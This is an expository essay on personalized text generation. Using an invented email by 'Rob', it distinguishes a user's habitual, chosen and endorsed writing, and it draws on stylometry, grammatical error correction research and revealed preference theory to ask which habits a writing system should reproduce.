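# Habitual writing and endorsed writing: what a personalized writing system should reproduce

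## What it can mean for a system to write like its user

Personalized text generation is the use of a language model to write in the manner of a particular person. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by adding one likely word after another. People use these programs to draft emails, reviews and posts that go out under their own names. Models tend to write in a generic manner without further guidance, so developers give them examples of the user's writing. It is hard to decide how closely the result should follow those examples, because people do not always write the way they would like to, and they sometimes send text that they would not stand by the next day.

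The following case is invented. Rob has missed a call with Marta, a colleague he knows well, and types this on his phone:

> hi marta, just wanted to say sorry for missing the call this morning! i definately had it down for 10 but didnt check the time zone. can we try again thursday? i'll bring the numbers this time! rob

This is Rob's *habitual writing*, the text a person produces unaided in ordinary conditions, with its errors, tics and regular choices. (A tic is a recurring phrase or habit that the writer uses without deciding to. "Just wanted to" opens about half of Rob's emails.) Now suppose that his email program offers him two rewrites, and that between meetings he sends this one:

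> Hi Marta, I wanted to sincerely apologize for missing our call this morning. I had it scheduled for 10 but neglected to check the time zone. Would Thursday work for you instead? I will have the figures ready. Best regards, Rob

That is his *chosen text*, the version a person picks, accepts or sends when several are on offer. The next day he finds it in his sent folder and winces. He has lunch with Marta every week, and the email reads like a letter from a bank. Had he thought about what he meant and how she would take it, he would have sent something else:

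> hi marta, sorry for missing the call this morning. i definitely had it down for 10 but didn't check the time zone. can we try again thursday? i'll bring the numbers this time! rob

A person's *endorsed text* is the version they would approve of after informed reflection on what it says, how it reads and how it presents them.

| Feature of the first email | Habitual | Chosen | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
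| "didnt" without its apostrophe | kept | gone | corrected |
| "definately" | kept | gone | corrected |
| "just wanted to" | kept | "I wanted to" | gone |
| Lower-case letters | kept | gone | kept |
| Two exclamation marks | both | none | one |

Rob's endorsed version is closer to his habits than his chosen one is, but this may not be true of other writers. Another writer with the same first email might, on reflection, prefer the capitals, or might keep "just wanted to" because it softens the apology. The email alone is not enough to tell which habits its writer would endorse. "Didnt" is probably a slip that he would correct if he noticed it, since he does put the apostrophe in "i'll", but there is no similar clue about the lower case.

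### Three targets that can come apart

Habitual and endorsed writing differ whenever a writer breaks a rule of style they believe in. In *Politics and the English Language* (1946), George Orwell tells writers to cut every word they can, and to prefer short words to long ones and the active to the passive. He admits that in the same essay he has "again and again committed the very faults I am protesting against". A system that copied Orwell's habits would reproduce those faults, while one that aimed at what he endorsed would have to write more plainly than he did. It could not apply his rules mechanically, though, because the last one is to break any of the others sooner than write something barbarous.

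The text a writer chooses can differ from both their habitual writing and the writing they endorse. In a study of 1,501 writers, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants routinely preferred the AI's text to their own but objected to many of the ways it changed how they came across.

The three can also coincide. Many people reread a quick message, find nothing wrong with it and would pick it over any alternative. But each target depends on something different. Habitual writing depends on the conditions in which someone writes, and Rob's messages would not contain "definately" if he wrote them on a laptop with a spelling checker. Chosen text depends on the options offered, and Rob might well have taken the version he later endorsed if the program had offered it. Endorsed text depends on reflection that mostly never happens, and philosophers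 disagree about how much reflection, and of what kind, would give the verdict authority.

### How personalized text generation works

The simplest way to personalize a language model is to paste some of the user's writing into the *prompt*, the text the model is given, and ask for new text in the same style. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 400 everyday authors in *Catch Me If You Can?*. For each test, they gave the model five randomly chosen texts by one author and a summary of what the new text should contain. The summary held the content fixed so that the test measured style. They then ran the results through programs that identify authors. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, imitated their authors more closely in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts. Adding more samples helped only a little.

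Those models are now old, but newer work has not settled how well models can imitate a writer. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites one experiment in which GPT-4o failed to get past programs that verify authorship, and another in which a more deliberate attack succeeded in up to 78 percent of attempts.

Most people have written far more than five texts, so the usual system searches their past writing before drafting. This is *retrieval*, which the survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) calls the dominant approach for writing assistants. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The program turns the new task and each of the user's past texts into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then puts the four past texts that best match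 the task into the prompt, with an instruction such as "Following the given patterns". If Rob asks for an apology, the search will probably find four of his earlier apologies, several of which will open with "just wanted to". The procedure does not check which of these patterns he would want to keep.

Patel and colleagues add a step in which the model writes a profile of the user under 28 headings, including punctuation habits, hedging and capitalization, and then revises its draft against the profile. The profile also lists things to avoid. In one of their examples, this list included the first person because the author's four sample abstracts were impersonal, but the next abstract the author actually wrote used "we propose". So an entry under "avoid" can record what a writer happened not to do in a few samples, and isn't evidence that the writer dislikes doing it.

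*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself. The developer trains it further on a small set of the user's own texts until it is likely to produce text like theirs. Emails rarely come with the instructions that led to them, so one method has a language model invent, for each real email, a request that the email could have answered. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) reports that training on about 75 emails gives word-overlap scores comparable to training on hundreds, and that human raters took more than half of the resulting emails for genuine even when primed to be suspicious.

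Iofinova and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on the emails of two employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose correspondence is now public. They asked both models for an email to a friend called Drew requesting money for a new phone. The model trained on Jeff's emails wrote "Hey Drew: Broke my phone." The one trained on Kay's began "Sorry to bother you, but I broke my phone." They present this as a danger because a fraudster could send such emails. A fraudster wants habitual writing, slips included, because that is what the recipient expects, but Jeff may not want the same from a system that works for him.

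A developer can also steer a model with a *reward function*, a rule that scores a text for a prompt. Training can then push the model towards texts with higher scores, or the program can simply generate several drafts and keep the best. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefReward*, do the latter. Their method describes any text by how its weight is spread over 41 labels such as formal, concise, vivid and humor. It averages these descriptions over the user's past texts, generates ten drafts, and gives each draft the score

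*R* = −KL(*p* ‖ *p̄*),

where *p* is the spread for the draft, *p̄* is the user's average and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first departs from the second. KL is zero when the two are identical and otherwise positive, so no draft can score above zero.

Suppose, with made-up numbers and only two labels, that Rob's past emails average 0.8 informal and 0.2 formal. A draft with exactly that mix scores 0, one split evenly between the two scores about −0.22, and one that is 0.95 informal scores about −0.09. The program keeps the draft that matches his average, even if Rob has been trying for years to sound a little more formal. Labels like these would barely register a misspelling such as "definately", so the method pulls drafts towards Rob's usual tone but has little effect on whether they repeat his spelling mistakes. Which of a person's habits a system reproduces therefore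 depends partly on what its score happens to measure.

The terms researchers use for this work tend to obscure the choice of target. Wu and colleagues call the text the user actually wrote the "desired personalized response". *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) defines the task as inferring a user's "writing style preferences" from the user's history. Both phrases treat what someone wrote as what they want, and some training methods build in the same assumption by ranking a user's samples above any model output.

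Yeh, Ramos and colleagues (2024) built *GhostWriter*, an editor that learns a style from the text a user types but also lets the user rewrite the description of that style or mark passages as liked or disliked. For one task in their study, they asked the 18 participants to bring a sample in a style they wanted to emulate, which could be someone else's writing.

### Reading taste, register and personal style

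A person's taste as a reader is a poor guide to any of the three targets. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), participants who did not know that a model had written some of the fact-checking articles said they preferred those articles for their clear organization, professional manner, and calm, neutral tone. Someone may want that tone in an article about a virus but not in their own apology to a friend. This matters in practice because chatbots receive a lot of approval for their answers, which is evidence of what users like to read rather than what they would sign.

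Personal style should also be distinguished from *register*, the variation in language that a situation calls for. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad explain register features by their function. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because people are interacting directly. They say style features have no such function and instead reflect aesthetic preferences associated with an author or a period. This report uses "personal style" a little more broadly, to mean all the language habits that distinguish one writer from others, apart from those the situation or text type demands. Some of these habits are tics that express no preference.

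Almost anyone in Rob's situation would include the greeting, the apology and the proposal of a new day in the email. The lower case is less clear. If he also writes to clients in lower case, it is a personal habit. If he uses capitals for clients and drops them for Marta, it is at least partly register, and a system that used lower case in a letter to a client would be copying him wrongly by any standard, including the habitual one. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of AI writing assistance, gives a similar warning about emails and cover letters.

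Individual style and register may not be clearly separable. In *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, Grieve (2023) compared 130 newspaper columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore, two conservative British columnists of similar background who wrote for the same paper. He analyzed the columns once with the word-counting methods used to identify authors and once with the methods linguists use to describe registers, and both found nearly the same differences. He concludes that authors are distinguishable because each writes in a slightly different register, even on the same kind of occasion. Two columnists are narrow evidence for such a general claim, but it fits a 1948 definition by the linguist Bernard Bloch, which Grieve cites, of a person's idiolect as the possible utterances of one speaker, at one time, to one other speaker. *The role of situation in individual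 style* (2023), which follows four American presidents through their memoirs, official letters and public addresses, likewise finds that accounts of individual style are more accurate when they include the situation.

If that is right, Rob writes differently to Marta from his phone than he does to clients, so a system has no single style of his to copy. Samples from one setting are weak evidence of how he writes in the other.

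### What a user wants, and how one could tell

What a user wants from text written in their name could differ from one feature to the next, as it does for Rob, who wants his spelling corrected and his lower case left alone. It could also differ by task. Rob might readily accept a machine's wording in an expense query but resent it in a note of condolence.

Each target requires different evidence. Past writing shows a person's habits if it comes from similar situations. Choices between versions show what a person prefers among the options offered, under whatever time pressure they faced. To learn what people endorse, a researcher has to ask them, preferably after a delay and once they know something about how readers responded to the text. Even then, people may be wrong about themselves. Whether a text sounds like its author is a separate question, and the author's judgment might differ from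 the result of a program that compares texts. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) tested this possibility.

*Who Owns the Text?* reports that suggestions based on a profile of the writer's style raised the writer's sense of owning the text by about 0.43 points and the share of AI text they used by about 5 percentage points. People evidently wanted something of their own manner in the draft, but this result fits several targets. The kind of profile the study recommends covers traits such as tone, formality, sentence structure and word choice, and someone could welcome all of those without wanting any of their slips or tics reproduced. To separate the targets, an experiment would have to vary the apostrophe, the lower case and the opener one at a time, then ask the writers again some time after they wrote the email.

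## Errors, tics and marks of identity in habitual writing

A faithful copy of Rob's first email would repeat all its oddities, including "didnt" and the second exclamation mark. Whether he would want an oddity reproduced depends largely on why he wrote it. He may have mistyped one, never learned the rule behind another and chosen a third.

### Five kinds of feature

Most of what looks unusual in a person's habitual writing belongs to one of five kinds. All the tests in the table require asking the writer, or people who write similarly, rather than only examining the text.

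| Kind | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The writer corrects it on noticing it | "didnt", if Rob was typing in a hurry |
| Gap in skill | The writer sees nothing wrong with it, but accepts the correction once someone explains the rule | "definately", if Rob believes that this is the spelling |
| Tic | The writer never decided to use it and may not know how often it occurs | "just wanted to" at the start of half of Rob's emails |
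| Deliberate signature | The writer can say why it is there, and puts it back if someone takes it out | an unusual sign-off that the writer chose years ago |
| Community feature | Other people who share the writer's dialect, first language or social group use it and consider it correct | "please do the needful" in Indian business English |

Writers would want to correct both their slips and their gaps in skill, but someone who slips usually gets the same word right elsewhere. If Rob types "didn't" correctly nine times out of ten, a program with enough of his emails could identify the tenth as an accident. Someone with a gap in skill makes the same mistake every time, and a program that looks for regularities can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a style. The program therefore becomes more likely to copy a mistake the more consistently the writer makes it.

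Tics and deliberate signatures are also hard to tell apart from the text alone, because both are regular. A signature is a habit the writer has chosen, so a tic can become a signature without any change in the text. If a colleague tells Rob that half of his emails open with "just wanted to", he might be embarrassed and stop, or he might decide that he likes how it sounds and keep it as a signature.

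Whether a community feature counts as an error depends on whose rules apply. A checker built on American usage may flag "please do the needful", even though the phrase breaks no rule that the writer or their colleagues hold. The phrase does little to distinguish the writer from those colleagues, but it distinguishes the whole group from most other people who use the same software.

The form of a word doesn't settle whether it is an error, a tic or a mark of identity. Rob's "didnt" could be a deliberate signature, although the apostrophe in his "i'll" seemed to show that it was a slip. George Bernard Shaw wrote "didnt" and "dont" on principle, and kept the apostrophe only where leaving it out would spell another word, as "he'll" would become "hell". Rob's email fits that rule, because "i'll" without its apostrophe would read "ill".

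It could also be any of the other three. A schoolchild may write "didnt" because nobody has explained apostrophes. Another person may have relied on a phone that inserted them automatically, then changed phones and kept typing the same way without thinking. In some group chats nearly everyone drops apostrophes, and a member who used them would seem stiff. More samples would help a little. If Rob's laptop emails have apostrophes and his phone emails don't, the phone is probably the cause. But more samples wouldn't show whether he minds the missing apostrophes, and the quickest way to find out is to ask him.

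### How programs measure habit

Programs that identify authors measure regularities in writing, whatever their cause. One approach counts *function words* such as "the", "of" and "but". These words depend little on a text's topic and few people choose them consciously, so a writer tends to use them at fairly steady rates from one text to the next. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such counts to work out who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers. One clue was that Alexander Hamilton used "upon" far more often than James Madison did.

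Other programs count short strings of characters, so they pick up misspellings, missing apostrophes, emojis and runs of exclamation marks. For example, the three-character string "dnt" occurs in "didnt" but not in "didn't". These counts don't distinguish accidental errors from marks of the writer's identity.

Researchers use these measurements for *authorship attribution*, which means picking the most likely writer of a text from a list of candidates, and *authorship verification*, which means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts.

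Many recent programs for either task use a *style embedding*, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts by the same author get similar lists. A neural network learns to compute these numbers by training on a large collection of texts whose authors are known. No one specifies which habits the numbers should reflect, and it is usually hard to say afterwards which habits a given number does reflect.

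To compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, programs usually compute their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. |*a*| is the square root of the sum of *a*'s squared entries. For lists of counts, the similarity runs from 0, when the two texts share no features, to 1, when they have all the features in the same proportions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Length doesn't affect either measure, so a long email and a short one with the same proportions of features count as identical.

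A real embedding typically has hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The next table shows how often "the", "just" and exclamation marks appear in Rob's three emails and compares each email with the first.

| Email | "the" | "just" | "!" | Similarity to the first | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chosen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
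| Endorsed | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

For the endorsed email, the top of the fraction is 3×3 + 1×0 + 2×1 = 11. The bottom is √14 × √10, or about 11.83, which gives a similarity of 0.93.

The endorsed email is closer than the one he sent, but an unchanged copy of the first email is closer still, so a system trained to reduce this distance would put "just" and the second exclamation mark back in. Training would not lead it to restore "definately", because none of the three counts measures spelling. If the list included character counts, the system would restore the misspelling too.

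A verifier also needs a distance threshold below which it treats two texts as one person's work. To set one, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* compares pairs of Amazon reviews, each about 700 words long, from a pool of 2,144 people. With the best of six embedding models, the average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people. A threshold of 0.26 best separated the two groups. Given one same-author pair and one different-author pair, the model placed the same-author pair closer together about 96% of the time. It makes some mistakes because certain people's reviews differ from each other as much as reviews by different people do.

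### How well models reproduce habit

Wang and colleagues' test of everyday authors used both attribution and verification. It covered emails by 150 people, blogs by 100, forum posts by 100 and news articles by 50, and each model wrote more than 40,000 texts. The researchers also ran four of the models without writing samples, giving them only a summary of the content. The table gives the percentage of texts by those four models that the verifier attributed to the target author.

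| Genre | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97 | 93–94 |
| Emails | 96–97 | 85–86 |
| Forum posts | 56–66 | 49–57 |
| Blogs | 17–21 | 8–10 |

The right-hand column makes the high scores for news and email less impressive. The verifier accepted over 90 percent of the news articles from a model that had never seen the journalist's writing and so could not have been imitating it. The programs evidently respond to topic as well as style, and Wang and colleagues point out that each journalist tends to cover a particular subject. The email result is more convincing on the attribution test, which measured how often the true author was among the program's five best guesses. Writing samples raised that rate from under 30 percent to around 60 percent.

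In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues chose the five samples by topic instead of at random, which is close to what retrieval does. Attribution for emails fell from 69 to 36 percent, and it roughly halved for blogs and forum posts. They suggest that samples on one topic show too little of the writer's range. If so, a system that answers Rob's request for an apology by looking up his old apologies may learn how he apologizes but miss his broader writing habits.

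Somewhat newer models did no better on a harder test. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, six models available in January 2026 received three reviews by one person and imitated that person in a review of a different kind of product. The 100 people they imitated were the most consistent reviewers in the pool. Gemini 3 Pro got below the 0.26 threshold in 32.5 percent of its attempts, Claude Opus in 2.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 percent. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. For those three and Grok, imitations were on average further from the target's reviews than a stranger's review would have been.

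Much of Gemini 3 Pro's lead came from copying whole sentences. Under each of the two prompts, around 700 of its sentences exactly matched one in the samples, even though the second prompt told the models not to copy. When the researchers compared one half of each reviewer's own reviews with the other half, they found only 58 exact matches across all 100 people. The other five models reused the reviewers' favorite phrases less than the reviewers did, and so lost many of their verbal tics.

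In the same experiment, five of the six models found it easier to imitate a person whose reviews were similar to each other. An unusual style made no reliable difference. The first result fits the point about gaps in skill, since someone who makes the same mistake in every review gives the model a consistent pattern to follow.

People who know the writer may notice different things than a program does. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used friends as judges in the Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with two others under aliases, a friend writing normally and a player imitating that friend. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that the judge can't identify the friend by asking about shared memories. In 30 rounds between humans, the judge picked the real friend 17 times.

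The researchers then built a program to imitate a member of their team. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro his personality scores, a description of his style, a short autobiography and relevant excerpts from ten years of his messages. When the program played against a human friend who was also imitating him, his friends took the program for him in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against him, they picked him in 13 of 20 rounds. These results do not differ reliably from guessing, and only one person was imitated, so the game cannot yet show how good such imitations are.

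The players said they went by typos, unusual spellings, emojis, word choice and personality. Five of the seven friends who chose the program over the real man said they had relied on style. Others recognized the program because it overdid his habits. One complained about "the overuse of emojis", and another had seen "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third said the man usually writes "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, and the program had used it much too early.

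A habit includes how often something occurs and where. Rob opens about half of his emails with "just wanted to", so a program that opened all of them that way would not reproduce even his habitual writing accurately. His colleagues, who don't notice the phrase now, would also start joking about it.

Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, tested the effect of removing users' habits from their writing samples. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the past tweets of 250 Twitter users and asked it to paraphrase another tweet to match each user. Two other models then judged whether the paraphrase or a human-written version was more personal to the user. The judges picked the paraphrase 49.7 percent of the time, about what one would expect if they couldn't tell the difference. In a second run, Claude first rewrote the past tweets as formal prose without slang, abbreviations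 or identifying details. The judges then picked the paraphrase only 13.0 percent of the time, although they found that 95 percent of the rewritten tweet histories had kept their meaning.

It is unclear how much of that drop is due to style. Besides the slang, the rewriting removed nearly all the cultural references and many personal details, and any of these could make a tweet seem personal. The two judges also disagreed considerably. In the second run, one picked the paraphrase in 22 percent of cases and the other in under 4 percent. A check with 15 postgraduates gave a result in the same direction, but the group was very small.

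Even so, the experiment is a reason not to clean up a user's samples before a system learns from them. Correcting the spelling in Rob's old emails first would probably do little harm. Turning them into standard prose would also remove the lower case, which he wants to keep, and leave the system no evidence that he ever used it. Close imitation carries its own risk, because cheap personalized models also make it practical to impersonate specific people at scale, as Iofinova and colleagues argue.

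### Why "fix the errors" is not a neutral instruction

A natural compromise is to copy everything about a person's writing except the mistakes. Researchers in *grammatical error correction*, the field that builds programs to correct writing, have disagreed for years about what this involves. Consider an invented sentence from Ana, who writes English as her second language:

> I have sent the report yesterday and I wait now for your comments.

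A *minimal edit* changes only what breaks a rule:

> I sent the report yesterday and I am now waiting for your comments.

A *fluency edit* aims at what a skilled native speaker might have written:

> I sent the report yesterday and look forward to hearing your thoughts.

Research on grammatical error correction long relied on texts in which experts had labeled and corrected each error, which favors minimal edits. In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016) argued that this practice produces sentences that native speakers still find unacceptable. They wanted the field to aim for native fluency and judge programs against rewrites of whole sentences. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) followed with *JFLEG*, a test set in which editors had rewritten sentences to be correct and to sound more native.

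They have a point, since a sentence can obey every rule and still be awkward, and readers may hold that against its writer. But Ana did not ask to sound native. The fluency edit replaced "comments" with "thoughts" and turned her plain statement that she is waiting into a polite formula. She may have wanted the plain statement because the report is overdue. Of the five kinds, minimal edits mostly affect slips and gaps in skill, whereas fluency edits can also remove tics, signatures and community features. Minimal edits carry some risk too, since a program that made them would restore the apostrophes Shaw deliberately left out.

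Language models tend towards the freer kind of editing. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, found that ChatGPT's corrections were very fluent but tended to change more than the errors required. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and a newer model may be better at leaving things alone when told to, but the concern remains. Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, cite work by Abdulhai and colleagues which found that AI writing assistance can flatten people's style and shift their meaning towards more conventional views.

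### Hard cases

The tests for the five kinds work best for a writer like Rob, who can usually see his own mistakes and whose usage matches that of the people who built the software.

**Writers with dyslexia.** Someone with dyslexia may know how to spell a word and still not see, on rereading, that they have misspelled it. This is by definition a slip, since they would correct it if they noticed it, but they may need help noticing. The misspelling may also vary from one email to the next, so a program cannot always find the intended spelling by looking for the one the writer uses most often. Reproducing these errors would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to help with spelling.

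*LaMPost* (2022) describes an email-writing tool for adults with dyslexia. During more than a year of work with the dyslexia community, its designers interviewed seven adults with dyslexia about how they write and what they find difficult, then asked them as a group to assess ideas for the tool. Seven people can't represent everyone with dyslexia, but asking them was the right way to start. Their old emails would have shown which errors they made, but not which ones bothered them or whether they wanted other help. Someone who is glad to have their spelling corrected may not want their wording changed, since AI text can make its writer seem more educated.

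**Second-language writers.** Ana's "I have sent the report yesterday" probably reflects a gap in skill. If someone explains that English doesn't normally combine that tense with "yesterday", she will most likely accept the correction. But suppose she also closes her emails with a formal courtesy translated from her first language. She may know that native speakers find it old-fashioned and keep it anyway, because a shorter closing feels rude to her. Both features come from her first language, and a program that compares her English with a native speaker's would treat both as departures from the norm, but she would want to lose only the first.

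Her samples will also go out of date faster than Rob's. If she learns the rule about "yesterday" this spring, a system trained on last year's emails will keep producing the tense she used before, in her name. More samples would make this worse if they came from the same period.

The Indian English word *prepone*, meaning to move something to an earlier time, is standard in India but looks like a mistake to many people elsewhere. A system can remove such features without marking them as errors, by suggesting something else. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 Indian and American participants were randomly assigned to write with or without AI suggestions as they typed. The writing tasks were meant to bring out cultural practices and values. The suggestions drew the Indian participants towards Western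 ways of writing. They also increased the Americans' productivity more, so the Indian participants had to put in more effort for a similar benefit.

Because participants were randomly assigned to see suggestions or not, the experiment is good evidence that the suggestions caused the drift. It is weaker evidence about what the Indian participants wanted. An Indian consultant writing to a client in Chicago may prefer American usage, and would then be adjusting to the situation, as Rob does with his clients. But a writer who drifts by accepting small suggestions one at a time hasn't chosen American usage. If the system later uses the finished texts as samples, it will learn the drift as the writer's habit and push further in the same direction.

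Weinberg and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in speech. Their lead author, who grew up in Argentina, lost the ability to speak at fifteen. The Spanish voices available for his speech device came from Mexico and Spain, and he felt like an outsider among his friends because he no longer sounded like them. The voices spoke correct Spanish. An error checker would likewise find nothing wrong with an Indian writer's email after the suggestions had changed it.

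Some people now put typos into their messages on purpose so that readers won't think a chatbot wrote them. Such a typo looks like a slip, but its writer would put it back if a spelling checker removed it, so by the tests above it is a deliberate signature. It is an odd signature because it is meant to show that a human was typing but doesn't identify the writer. It will stop working once readers learn that programs can add typos too.

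A program that has only the finished messages cannot tell planted typos from accidental ones and will copy both. People who plant typos may want this, but it could mislead their readers. When Rob types "definately" on his phone, Marta has some reason to think that he wrote the message himself, and in a hurry. If a program adds the same misspelling to a message that Rob barely looked at, she will draw the same conclusion and be wrong. Even a genuine typo does not prove that a person wrote the rest of the message, because people sometimes introduce typos when they revise a machine's draft.

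## Revealed preference and what a person's writing behaviour can show

A system that learns from someone's past emails usually depends on the assumption that what people do is good evidence of what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from what a person does, rather than from what the person says, a *revealed preference*. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about when this inference is justified, and much of their argument applies to writing.

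### What a choice reveals

Revealed preference theory began with a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Economists at the time explained purchases by their utility, roughly the satisfaction they gave the buyer, but had no accepted way to measure it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that Samuelson wanted to do without utility and derive the laws of demand from observable choices alone. Older models derived a person's choices from their preferences. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, revealed preference theory starts from the choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them.

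A person who picks A from a set of options that also includes B has revealed a preference for A over B. A shopper who buys butter when she could have afforded olive oil reveals that she prefers the butter. If the oil cost more than she had, her purchase doesn't show which she prefers. An observer therefore needs to know what else was available as well as what she took.

The theory also requires choices to be consistent. Under the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, someone who picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. If a person's choices meet this condition and some stronger ones, an economist can construct a ranking that fits those choices and use it to predict the person's future choices.

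People can break the weak axiom for good reasons. In an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. Writers may do something similar. Suppose a woman always avoids the most and least formal drafts she is offered. She picks the neutral draft when the other two are casual and formal, but the formal draft when the other two are neutral and very formal. Her choices reveal a preference for neutral over formal and also for formal over neutral. If a program stored only the drafts she picked, her tastes would appear contradictory even though she follows a simple rule.

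Sen (1973) was an early critic of revealed preference theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, one of his arguments is that choices can "reveal" a preference only if there is a state of mind behind them to reveal. A given choice may not express that state, because people sometimes act strategically or hide what they prefer.

*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) illustrates the problem using the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His choice shows only that he would rather riot than not, which is trivially true. He may not want a new government and may have joined only because he thinks it dangerous to stand aside.

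Rob's choice of email has the same two readings. He had his own draft and two rewrites, and he sent the formal rewrite. This shows that he preferred it to the other two when he sent it between meetings. It doesn't show that he likes formality, and it isn't evidence about the version he endorsed the next day, which nobody had offered him.

Sen later criticized economists for using a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, choices and idea of what should be done. In a 1977 passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". A system that uses one ranking of Rob's possible emails to represent both what he sends and what he thinks he should send treats him as someone with no use for that distinction.

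### Options that the writer does not see

A person may not know that an option is available to them. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably predict her later choices badly. To infer a preference from a choice, the observer also has to know what the chooser believed about the options.

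A person's choices depend on what they pay attention to as well as what they believe. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order. This person ignores the contents and picks A because that file is on top, but the choice makes it look as if they think A is the better candidate.

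"Definately" is a similar case. Rob could have typed "definitely", but he did not weigh the two spellings and reject the correct one. If he mistyped the word, he never chose that spelling at all. If he believes "definately" is correct, he was trying to spell the word correctly. In that case, his behavior is some evidence that he wants the correct form, which is the opposite of what a program would learn by copying his letters.

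Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this criticism. She argues that economists can keep the theory if they allow a "limited mentalism" about the options, meaning that they take some account of the chooser's beliefs. According to Beck, her proposal requires the description of an option to fit what the person believes about it and to include any perceived feature that would change the person's choice.

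Describing a choice by what the writer believed works well for spelling. Rob types "definately" but would type something else if he believed it was a misspelling, so an observer has to record whether he believed that. George Bernard Shaw knew that "didnt" lacked an apostrophe and wrote it anyway. He was choosing the form without the apostrophe, and his choice revealed a preference for it.

Beck replies that the proposal implicitly reintroduces preferences, because the features that would change a person's choice are the ones the person cares about. An observer therefore has to know something about the person's preferences before describing the options. Beck seems right, at least for personalized writing. Thoma's conditions give the right answer for Rob and Shaw only if the observer knows what each man believed and what would have changed his mind, and sent emails rarely show either.

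### From "people write this way" to "write this way for them"

The intuitive case for copying habitual writing is that people write a certain way, so they want a system to write that way for them. This argument requires four premises about some feature X of a person's writing and an alternative Y.

1. *Regularity*: the person writes X in situations like this one.
2. *Awareness*: the person knew that they could write Y instead, and had it in mind.
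3. *Preference*: the person preferred writing X to writing Y.
4. *Transfer*: the person would still prefer X if a system did the writing.

If all four are true, the system has a good reason to write X. The table shows how well each one holds for four of the kinds of feature described earlier.

| Premise | Slip | Gap in skill | Tic | Deliberate signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | usually false | true | true | true |
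| Awareness | false | false | usually false | true |
| Preference | false | false | unclear | true |
| Transfer | false | false | unclear | usually true |

The argument fails at an early step for slips. Rob normally writes "didn't", so the occasional "didnt" isn't his habit, and he would correct it if he saw it.

Gaps in skill are the most misleading because they can produce perfectly regular behaviour. Rubinstein and Salant describe an extreme case in which a person's choices are entirely consistent but make him as unhappy as possible, perhaps because he follows a bad rule of thumb. An economist could construct a preference ranking that fits all his choices, but it would be the reverse of what he wants. Similarly, Ana writes "I have sent the report yesterday" because she consistently follows an incorrect rule about tenses.

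Tics are harder to judge. Unlike Ana, Rob knows other ways to open an email, but he writes "just wanted to" before any of them comes to mind. Someone who treats behavior as evidence of preference could point out that he has sent hundreds of these emails, must have reread some of them, and has never changed the opening. That is some evidence that the phrase doesn't bother him, but it would be much better evidence if he had noticed the phrase.

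The argument from revealed preference works best for distinctive features that a writer includes deliberately, but even then the preference may not extend to text a program writes for her. Suppose a woman ends every email to her sister with two lines of comic verse. She knows she could leave them out, and she likes writing them. She may still not want a program to write them for her, because the point is that she makes them up herself.

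Transfer also fails for habits that save effort. Someone who writes two-line emails on his phone may know that four lines would be friendlier, but choose two because the other two would take him a minute to type. He is like a shopper who buys margarine because butter costs twice as much. A writing system removes almost all the effort of writing the longer email. His old emails don't show which length he would choose then, and a system that copied their length would be saving typing that he no longer has to do.

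### Writing, editing and choosing compared

A system can observe a person writing unaided, editing a draft, or choosing between finished versions. These behaviours give different evidence because the person has different options in each.

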